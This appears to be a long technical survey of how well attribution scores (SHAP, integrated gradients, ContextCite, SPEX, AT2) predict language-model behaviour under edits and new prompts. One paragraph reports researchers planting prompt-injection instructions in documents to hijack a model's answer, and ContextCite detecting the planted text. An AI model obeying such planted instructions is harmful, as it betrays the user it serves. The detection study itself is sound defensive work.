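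No other feature matters, so by linearity and completeness the score must equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0, which is 5 for both models. But between 9 and 11, model A's output rises and model B's falls. If model A's output at 0 were 5 instead of −5, its score would be −5, but its behaviour between 9 and 11 would stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, the set contains a model with both.

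#### How far the theorems reach

A worst-case theorem does not show whether the scores fail for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. One is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

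Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image collections. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted either the direction of the output's change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. None of the experiments used a language model.

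The theorems do not cover some methods and questions. A plain gradient is not complete, and it reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. Most methods correctly identify a linear model. Ablation scores are not complete either, and they show what one deletion does because they come from running the model with that deletion. SHAP and integrated gradients scores still add up to the correct total, but users seldom ask about that total.

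Another way to test a model's sensitivity is to run it many times. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a test using about 20,000 runs has a more than 90% chance of detecting sensitivity to any of ten pixels and raises no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too steeply.

The theorems assume features that vary continuously, but tokens are discrete items from a vocabulary. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the same proof works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so the argument probably extends to replacing one word with another. It is weaker when a word can only be present or absent, because there are no intermediate values at which the model could behave differently.

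#### What a reader learns from an explanation

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start with every function that the model could be, given what the reader already knows about it. They keep the functions that match the model's output on the explained input, and then remove those that would produce a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

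By this standard, the gradient of an arbitrary smooth function is uninformative, because one can bend the function in a tiny region around the input to give it any slope there without changing it anywhere else. The result holds even for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have small, steep ripples, since the slope at one point may reflect only a ripple and not the overall trend. SHAP uses outputs from a much larger region, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

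Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard. Training doesn't pick a function at random from everything a network could represent, and an explanation might rule out most of the plausible functions while leaving enough implausible ones to fit random labels. They also restrict their analysis to tabular data. So their results, like those of Bilodeau and colleagues, do not prove that a heatmap of a language model is useless, but they do mean that anyone who uses one to predict behaviour on other inputs needs a separate reason to think that the model is simple in the relevant region.

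### Scores as local approximations

A score describes the model best on the inputs that went into computing it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all fit a linear formula to the model, and differ only in the inputs they fit it to and in how they measure the error. They call the set of inputs a neighbourhood. For seven of the methods it is roughly as follows:

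| Method | Inputs on which the formula approximates the model |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The original with vanishingly small random noise |
| SmoothGrad | The original with larger random noise |
| Gradient × input | The original shrunk very slightly towards zero |
| Integrated gradients | The original shrunk by every factor between 0 and 1 |
| Ablation | Copies with one part removed |
| LIME | Copies with random parts removed, with more weight on those close to the original |
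| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values) | Copies with random parts removed, weighted by the Shapley formula |

This view leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. If d is the smallest worst-case error that a linear formula can achieve over all inputs, then any formula that fits well in one neighbourhood has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood.

For "not good", d is 0.75, which is the error left when LIME weights all four versions of the text equally. The ablation scores fit three versions exactly but are off by 3 on the empty text, so the better formula depends on which versions the forecaster has to predict.

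If the model is itself linear, a formula fitted in one neighbourhood can describe it everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a sanity check for attribution methods. They also warn that the usual LIME software doesn't hold back any altered copies of the input for testing, so its formula may fit the copies used to create it but predict others less well.

None of the neighbourhoods in the table consists of realistic edits. Someone who wants to know how Dave's hobbies depend on his city could run the model on profiles with many different cities and jobs, then fit a formula to the results. The scores would then describe the kind of change they care about, but only for cities and jobs like those in the sample.

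### Interactions and redundancy

Even within a single prompt, the scores leave out interactions, which one can calculate for two words as follows:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For "not good", this gives −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3. This number and the separate effects of −1 and 2 together give the exact ratings of all four versions. For example, the full phrase is rated 0 − 1 + 2 − 3 = −2.

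Two clues that support the same answer show how much an ordinary score can hide. Suppose that the target is the logit of "golf" minus the logit of "hiking", so a positive value means that the model chooses golf. In one model, either the city or the job is enough for golf. In another, golf requires both:

| Clues in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
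| City only | 2 | −2 |
| Job only | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each clue | 2 | 2 |
| Ablation score of each clue | 0 | 4 |
| Interaction | −4 | 4 |

The Shapley values are identical for both models, but given a new prompt with only one clue, one model outputs golf and the other outputs hiking. A reader could not correctly predict both outputs from these scores.

Ablation scores separate the two models and correctly predict the effect of deleting one clue, but not the effect of deleting both. If either clue is enough, both scores are zero, so their sum predicts no change, but the answer flips from golf to hiking. If both clues are necessary, the sum predicts a fall of 8, but the actual fall is 4. A negative interaction, like the −4, indicates redundancy, where the clues overlap, and a positive one indicates synergy, where the clues have more effect together than separately.

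Adding or removing one token can also change another token's score. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies AttnLRP to Google's Gemma 3 model on a prompt about classifying radiology reports. Removing "pulmonary" would increase the importance of "embolism", so the score of "embolism" in the full prompt would understate its importance in a prompt without "pulmonary".

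### Recovering interactions with SPEX and ProxySPEX

The obvious remedy, measuring the interactions, quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts in a prompt grows. A prompt with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and more than 79 million groups of up to five parts. Earlier methods could handle only about 20 parts.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that usually only a few small groups of tokens have a large effect. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", ordinary methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. A reader who saw only the separate scores might expect "fails" to be positive in a review without "never" too.

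SPEX writes the model's output on a masked prompt as a sum over groups of parts:

f(masked prompt) = Σ over groups k of (−1)^(number of masked parts in k) × F(k)

Here F(k) is the coefficient of group k, and most coefficients are close to zero. To find the large ones, SPEX proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on masking patterns that combine the coefficients into several hundred sums. Because so few are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
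2. It runs the model again on shifted patterns, in which some parts switch between masked and unmasked. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the parts in its group have switched, so the sequence of signs identifies the group.
3. It corrects for misleading signs with an error-correcting code, a technique that engineers developed for recovering messages from noisy channels.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks for more in what remains.

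For 100 parts, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so 1,000 parts need about 30,000. An exhaustive search would need far more, but ContextCite estimated its additive scores for 98 sentences from only 32 runs.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. When a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. On film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one member from an important group were also among the most important. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts, then calculates the coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep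 nearly all of the accuracy.

The method still takes a lot of compute for long texts. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n parts, or roughly 4,900 to 19,800 runs for a 300-word review.

Both papers test their formulas on new random maskings of the same prompt, so they measure prediction directly. They use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. SPEX improved on additive methods by up to about 20%, and ProxySPEX by 15% to 25%. As Butler and colleagues increased the number of runs, the additive formula stopped improving but ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that the additive formula's remaining errors came from interactions and not from too little data. They also report that SHAP had an R² below zero on this kind of test, which means its scores predicted the output less accurately than the average output would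 have.

These are good results for predicting what happens when random words are removed from a known prompt. The tests used small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and text with about half its words masked. SPEX can fail if many groups of words have large effects, and ProxySPEX does worse if important groups do not contain important subgroups. The output is also harder to read than a heatmap, because it is a list of word groups and their coefficients.

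Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. They suggest that the model may have repeated its answer to the original puzzle, because 92% of the time it answered "False" to the statement that you should not pull the lever. SHAP gave strong negative scores to both occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, namely the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". If the model is repeating its original answer, it should also fail on other altered versions that contain these words. The interaction makes this prediction easier to formulate, but SPEX found the interaction using masked copies of a single version.

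#### Interactions can change with the template

Interactions between tokens can change from one prompt to another, just as single-token scores can. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept multiple-choice questions fixed and slightly changed the surrounding template. One question asks which animal does not lay eggs. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

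When a new template changed the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign, and fewer than 7% kept their sign and approximate size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Correctly predicting that the answer will not change therefore doesn't show that the scores used for the prediction still hold.

Some of this instability may come from how interactions are calculated. Qin and colleagues define the interaction of a group of words by adding and subtracting the model's outputs for all the group's subsets. A group of four words has 16 subsets, so if each output shifts by 0.1 in the least favourable direction, the interaction shifts by 1.6. Kang and colleagues chose a different formula for SPEX partly because this kind of interaction can amplify small variations. This amplification would also help explain why Qin and colleagues found interactions among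 few words more stable than interactions among many. Larger models and models with instruction training were less sensitive to the template, mainly because their interactions among few words were more stable.

### When scores do carry over

Scores are most likely to hold when tokens act almost independently. If each token adds the same amount to the target regardless of the others, its ablation score equals its Shapley value (with the same baseline), and the sum of several tokens' scores predicts the effect of deleting them together. One can check this by deleting two high-scoring tokens together and comparing the effect with the sum of their scores. The sum was about right in ContextCite's Antarctica example. But checking one pair does not cover the rest of the prompt, and a formula's R² on new maskings is a more thorough test.

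Gradients also predict the effects of small changes more reliably than those of large ones. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is a limit on how steep the function can be and on how quickly its slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the slope at the original input predicts the effect of a change of size d to within βd²/2. If the slope is 1 and β is 4, a change of 0.1 should raise the output by 0.1, give or take 0.02. A change of 1 should raise it by 1, give or take 2, so even the direction is uncertain. Replacing a word makes the input jump from one embedding to another, and a forecaster rarely knows β for a language model.

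*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) illustrates the effect of larger input changes with models that predict heart disease from patient records. The paper looks for a set of features that guarantees the prediction as long as their values stay fixed. On average, fixing 29% of the features was enough when the others could change only slightly, but the share rose to 61% when the others could take any value in the range of the training data.

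An edit that looks small to a person may not be small for the model, as the change to "ANSWERS" shows. So the number of altered words is a poor guide to whether a score still applies.

The token also has to play the same role in both inputs. "Palm Coast" may make the model favour golf in any profile that gives it as the person's home, but another profile might say that someone left Palm Coast because he was tired of golf. Bastings and colleagues planted single tokens that met this condition by design. Attribution scores do not show whether an ordinary word meets it, so the forecaster has to judge this from the text or from other runs of the model.

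Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing an explanation with a region of inputs in which it is known to change little. To apply this to prompts, a researcher could compute the score of "Palm Coast" in twenty different profiles, rather than the one that a single heatmap covers, and report how much it varies. If the phrase raised the probability of golf by a similar amount in all twenty, the researcher could reasonably predict a similar effect in the next profile of the same kind.

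## Predicting the effect of changing the same prompt

Attribution scores are most likely to predict a model's behaviour when the only change is to remove parts of the original prompt, because many methods compute the scores from such removals. The effects of realistic edits are harder to predict, because the scores show how much each word contributed but not what the model will do when a particular new word replaces it.

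### Adding up scores to predict removals

A common test of predictions about removals is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues borrowed for ContextCite from research on how training examples affect a model. It works as follows:

1. Divide the text into parts, such as sentences, and compute an attribution score for each part.
2. Remove a random set of parts and add up the scores of those that remain. The sum is the prediction.
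3. Run the model on the shortened text and record the probability of the original response.
4. Repeat this for many random removals, then calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities.

An LDS of 1 means that the sums put all the shortened texts in the right order, and 0 means that they are no help in ordering them. For example, suppose that sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0.5:

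| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the original response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.80 |
| A | 3 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The sums put the last two texts in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8.

The LDS depends only on the order, so it would still be 0.8 if the four probabilities were 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97, even though the model would then almost always keep its answer. The R² that Kang and colleagues used for SPEX is stricter because it also penalises predictions that are too high or too low.

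Attribution scores can have a high LDS and still predict the wrong answer. In the earlier example with two clues for golf, each clue had a Shapley value of 2 both in the model that needed only one clue and in the model that needed both. Over the four versions of the prompt, those scores have an LDS of about 0.82 for each model. Yet when only one clue is left, the first model chooses golf and the second chooses hiking.

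### ContextCite on sentences and words

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require facts from several documents, and news summaries. They used two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. ContextCite had a high LDS throughout. With only 32 ablations per prompt, it matched or beat leave-one-out scores, gradient norms, average attention, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that predicts the effects of removals well for one model may not do so for another.

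The test suits ContextCite because the LDS uses the same kind of random removals that ContextCite fits its scores to. Leave-one-out scores would still be the better choice for an editor who plans to delete a single sentence.

ContextCite's predictions were less accurate for words than for sentences. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a passage, its LDS was lower than it had been for sentences, though it still matched or beat the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A response may depend on many individual words, which makes the scores harder to estimate from a few ablations. Words also depend on each other more than sentences do, so adding up their scores is less accurate. The good results for sentences may not apply to a heatmap of tokens.

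Sentences can depend on each other too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so the deletion adds a false statement as well as removing a true one. They also expect the sums to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They advise users to set aside a few ablations and calculate the LDS for their own prompt. This is good advice because an average over 1,000 prompts can hide prompts where the scores fail.

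Attribution scores work best when one sentence controls the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, an attack called prompt injection. In one set of tests on Llama, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of the 91 successful attacks. It was less reliable when an injection made only a subtle change to the response. For example, one planted instruction made Phi-3-mini mention the wrong variety of pool in an otherwise normal answer about a pool player, and ContextCite did not rank that instruction first.

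The LDS concerns only the probability of the original response, so it doesn't test what the model would write instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they kept only the highest-scoring parts of a document and had Llama answer the question again. On average, the new answers were more accurate than those from the full document. Some answers must therefore have changed even though the deleted text had low scores, so low scores don't guarantee that the answer will stay the same. The paper says the likely explanation is that the model had found the right sentences the first time but misread them because the irrelevant text distracted it.

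### What AT2 carries over to new prompts

ContextCite needs new ablations for every prompt. AT2 instead learns its coefficients for the attention heads from ablations of 2,000 training prompts, then scores other prompts without further ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 unseen examples from each of several datasets. Its LDS was about the same as that of scores they fitted separately to each prompt using many ablations, and it consistently beat average attention and gradient norms.

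AT2 did about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task itself. It was trained only on removals of individual tokens, but the same coefficients also worked for whole sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found similar results with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that experiment, AT2 also estimated how the final answer depended on parts of the reasoning.

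AT2's way of estimating the effects of ablations does generalise to new prompts, but each score applies only to the prompt it was calculated for. To score a new prompt, AT2 needs the model's response and the attention weights from that run. If Dave moves from Palm Coast to Seattle, AT2 cannot use the old score for "Palm Coast" to predict his new hobbies. It can score "Seattle" only after the model has listed those hobbies, and that score then predicts the effect of removing "Seattle".

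### Estimating every single deletion

AT2 offers no guarantee that its estimate for a particular token is close to the truth. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one for single deletions, on the condition that the model responds smoothly enough as tokens fade out. They give each token a dial that runs from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where the model can no longer attend to it. The effect of turning the dials can be written as a series:

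effect = slope terms + curvature terms + higher terms

A gradient uses only the slopes, so it can underestimate the effect of turning a token's dial all the way to 1. Computing the higher terms exactly would take far too long, because the number of terms of degree r grows as nʳ for n tokens. Liaw and colleagues compute the slopes exactly with a backward pass. To estimate the higher terms for every token at once, they then turn all the dials together in random proportions and measure how the slopes change. For the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates, they remove the token and run the model.

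The condition, called stability, is that the higher terms shrink quickly:

size of the terms of degree r ≤ α / Bʳ

This must hold for every positive B, where α may depend on B but not on r. If it does, then with 99% probability all the estimates have an error of at most a constant times ε, and the number of model evaluations is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. For ε = 0.01 that expression is about 215, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. The actual number is some multiple of this, and each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can achieve this accuracy with substantially fewer evaluations.

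They found that the behaviour of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was consistent with stability on a small retrieval task. It is not known whether this holds for larger models on ordinary prompts, and it may depend on how tokens are faded out, since some methods do not satisfy the condition. The guarantee also covers only one deletion at a time, not the joint effect of several.

### Facts the model already knows

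A near-zero deletion score can be accurate and still lead to a bad prediction about an edit. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a model that answers a programming question using a document. One passage in the document correctly states that a function works in an older version of a software library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

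The low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage will have little effect. But if an editor changes the passage to say that the function doesn't work, the model might well follow the document over its training and change its answer. The deletion score doesn't predict this, because it measures the effect of leaving out a fact the model already knows, not of contradicting it. Trinh and colleagues point out that the LDS can't reveal the problem either, since it also measures removals.

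Trinh and colleagues gave a Llama model extra training and compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. They treat this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank. The change need not be a failure if the scores are meant to predict the effect of removing a passage, since a passage can become less necessary once the model has learned its content. Either way, scores from before a model update may no longer apply to the same prompt afterwards.

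### "Documentary" becomes "romance"

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested whether scores from one prompt predict the model's answers to realistic edits of it. In their main example, the question is whether two films are both documentaries. The passage describes each film as a documentary, and the model correctly answers "yes". Two token-level methods, integrated gradients and DiffMask, give high scores to both occurrences of "documentary". A reader would conclude from these scores that the model checks the type of each film.

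If so, changing either word to "romance" should change the answer to "no". Ye and colleagues changed the first, then the second, then both, and the model answered "yes" every time. The heatmaps looked sensible but led to the wrong prediction. Ye and colleagues also tried a method that scores pairs of tokens. It gave little weight to pairs involving "documentary" and more to other links with the question. These scores looked less convincing but matched the model's behaviour better.

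#### From a heatmap to a forecast

To find out how often this happens, they turned the reasoning into a procedure:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as that it compares the relevant properties of the two films.
2. Find the words that give these properties and write edited passages with substitutes.
3. Run the model on the edits. If at least one answer changes, count the hypothesis as true for that question.
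4. Using only the original prompt, add up the attribution scores of the property words. For pairwise methods, add up the scores of all pairs that include one of these words.
5. Predict that the answer will change if the total is above a threshold.

Ye and colleagues applied this to 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one text. Each question had four versions, including the original. The model's answer changed for 26 of the 50 questions, so always predicting a change would be right 52% of the time.

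Ye and colleagues also tested two kinds of edit that add a sentence. The first used 50 HotpotQA questions with a main part and a clause that narrows it down. One question asks what government position a certain woman held, and the correct answer is an ambassadorship. When they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model gave Clinton's position instead. The added sentence has no attribution score because it was not in the original prompt, so they used the share of the question's total score that fell on its main part. They predicted that the model would be easy to mislead when this share was high.

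The other test used 276 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with misleading sentences that earlier researchers had written. The prediction was that these sentences would not mislead the model if names and numbers in the question, such as "Super Bowl" and "50", had high scores.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Yes/no: accuracy | Yes/no: AUC | Two-part: accuracy | Two-part: AUC | SQuAD: accuracy | SQuAD: AUC |
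|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 52.0 | – | 56.0 | – | 52.1 | – |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 49.8 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
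| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer changed has a higher total than a randomly chosen question whose answer didn't. Where a high total predicts no change, AUC is the probability that it has a lower total. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

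The accuracy figures are inflated, because Ye and colleagues set each method's threshold to whatever gave the best accuracy on the same questions. On the yes/no questions, the model's confidence ranks the questions no better than guessing, with an AUC of 49.8%, but its accuracy at the best threshold is still 64%. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients reach 72% accuracy, which is only four more correct predictions out of 50. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and by that measure these three methods are clearly useful, at 70% to 75%.

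The best pairwise method applies integrated gradients to the links between tokens in each attention layer separately. Ye and colleagues developed it as an improvement on attention attribution, which changes all the layers at once. Scoring pairs suits yes/no questions, where the model has to relate the property words to the question. But on the two-part questions, the method's lead over SHAP and integrated gradients was not statistically significant, and on SQuAD it was only about two points more accurate than LIME. Scoring pairs also doesn't make a method accurate by itself, since Archipelago, another pairwise method, did worse than LIME in every test. Archipelago measures a pair's effect with almost all the other words masked, which often leaves a nonsensical question.

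SQuAD gives the most reliable figures because it has the most questions. LIME's accuracy there is 9 percentage points higher than that of the model's confidence, so the scores contain some information about how the model responds to edits. But even with the best threshold, they predict incorrectly for about a third of the questions.

#### What the forecast leaves out

The forecasts are also less specific than a user might want, because on the yes/no questions they indicate whether at least one of three edits will change the answer, but not which one. The heatmap alone would not have produced a forecast. People supplied the hypothesis, picked out the relevant words and decided what a high score should imply.

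Scores for words could not indicate the effect of some changes, such as reordering paragraphs. When Ye and colleagues did this, the model often changed its answer, probably because it had learned that answers tend to appear in the first paragraph. The edits were also not perfectly realistic. As they acknowledge, one altered passage describes an unlikely romance film about smoking.

These are early results from RoBERTa, which selects an answer instead of writing one, so they may not hold for current generative models. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fluent-replacement experiments, attribution scores did little or no better than random scores on a general-purpose model, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

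Running the model on a single edit that someone has already written is easier and more accurate than using any of these forecasts. Scores could be more useful for deciding which of several thousand prompts to test with edits first. An AUC of 70% would help with that, but it would be far from good enough to replace the tests.

### Measured effects of edited reviews

Predicting the size of an edit's effect is harder than predicting whether the answer will change. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Including the edited reviews, the dataset has 15,089 texts, and five people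 gave each one a star rating.

Abraham and colleagues measured the actual effect of an edit as the difference between a model's output probabilities for the two versions of the text, and compared it with the effect each explanation method predicted. They tested explanations based on concepts such as food quality, not on token scores, so the results are only indirect evidence about token attribution.

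For a BERT model that predicts one to five stars, the errors were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| A similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

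The "similar review" method is a simple baseline that uses no explanation. It finds another real review with the qualities that the edited one should have, such as bad food, good ambiance and bad service, and runs the model on it. The predicted change is the difference between that output and the output for the original review. This baseline had the smallest error in the size of the change and was close to the best at predicting its direction. S-Learner, which had the smallest overall distance between predicted and actual changes, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many other reviews and uses it to predict the output from the four qualities.

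ConceptSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for concepts, did worse than random predictions on direction and overall distance. TCAV, which uses gradients, was no better than random on direction. The comparison is not entirely fair, because S-Learner and the baseline account for whether the edit makes the food better or worse, and these two methods don't. But token scores usually have the same limitation. The score for "excellent" is the same whether an editor replaces the word with "terrible" or "decent", although the model will probably respond very differently.

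People's own ratings can also serve as a forecast of BERT's, without any explanation of the model. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and BERT's by 1.90. The same change in service raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42. Someone who assumed that BERT reacts as people do would have been nearly right about food but would have underestimated the effect of service.

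Even a perfect account of how BERT uses each quality would leave some uncertainty about an edit's effect, which also depends on the edit's wording. For 176 edits, there were two versions of the same change to the same review. People's ratings of the two versions differed by no more than one star in most pairs, but the average effect of changing bad service to good is also about one star.

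## Predicting answers to other questions

Scores from one prompt are less useful for predicting the answer to a different question than for predicting the effect of an edit to the same prompt, because most of the new question's words have no score. If "dull" has a large negative score in one film review, a forecaster has to guess whether it will have the same effect in another review, and how "tedious", which wasn't in the first review, will affect the answer.

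Researchers use simulatability tests to measure whether the scores help predict a model's answers. In these tests, a predictor forecasts the model's answers to new inputs, with and without explanations of the model's answers to other inputs. The gain is the difference in accuracy. For example, if explanations correct 50 wrong forecasts out of 1,000 but make 30 correct ones wrong, the gain is 2 percentage points. Early experiments used people as predictors. Later ones used small models trained for the purpose, or large language models that read the explanations in a prompt.

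### People as predictors

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran the first experiment designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test used altered versions of the inputs. Half of the alterations changed the output, so always predicting "no change" would be right half the time.

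Over the two tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on personal records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, give or take about 10. The experiment found no useful gain on text, but it was too small to rule one out. LIME may have helped more with the records because every record has the same features, such as age and education, so the score for one person's age is some guide to the score for the next person's, whereas most words in one review don't appear in the next.

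Two of the altered reviews show when scores can and cannot support a forecast. The model rated the first original, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. LIME gave positive scores to "funny" and "moment" and a score of −0.23 to "sucks". The altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar "bothers", so a reader could infer that the rating would stay positive. Among students who saw either LIME or an explanation based on similar reviews, five out of six forecasts were correct, compared with three out of six before they saw the explanation.

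The model also rated the second review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It rated the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had listed all three replaced words, but with scores below 0.04, while the constant in its formula was 0.91. A reader could not have predicted from these numbers that replacing the words would reverse the rating. Across all the explanation methods, only seven of 13 forecasts were correct.

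The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME had the highest average of the five methods on both kinds of data. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted more accurately when they rated an explanation more highly. On film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking users whether a heatmap is helpful is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them predict the model's output.

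*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar study with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with highlighted words, and guessed the model's output on the 20 without highlights. Workers were right 69% of the time if they had seen attention-based highlights, 68% if they had seen LIME highlights, and 75% if they had seen randomly chosen highlights. None of the differences were statistically significant.

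*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier studies had also found no definite benefit. In its own study, participants can edit a review and watch the model's prediction and the highlights change. They then try to edit reviews so that the model becomes less confident. This is closer to how a developer would investigate a model, but people who can run the model on their own edits may learn a lot without any scores, so the comparison group needs the same access to the model.

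### Students trained on highlights

People can study only a few dozen examples. To test the effect of thousands, Pruthi and colleagues trained small "student" models to imitate a "teacher" model. The teacher was a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. During training, a student received reviews, the teacher's outputs, and highlights on the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. At test time, it received new reviews without the highlights or the teacher's outputs.

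The students learned from the highlights either through a penalty that pulled their attention towards the highlighted tokens or through the extra task of predicting which tokens were highlighted. As controls, some students trained without highlights and others with random ones. A third control used the highlights as a code, with the first 10% of tokens highlighted for a positive output and the next 10% for a negative one. A predictor that received this code at test time could read every answer from it without learning anything about the teacher.

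For a student that was also a BERT model, the agreement with the teacher on new reviews, in percent, was as follows. The first two columns of results use the attention penalty and the last two the extra task:

| Highlights in training | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews | 4,000 reviews | 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
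| Code for the answer | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
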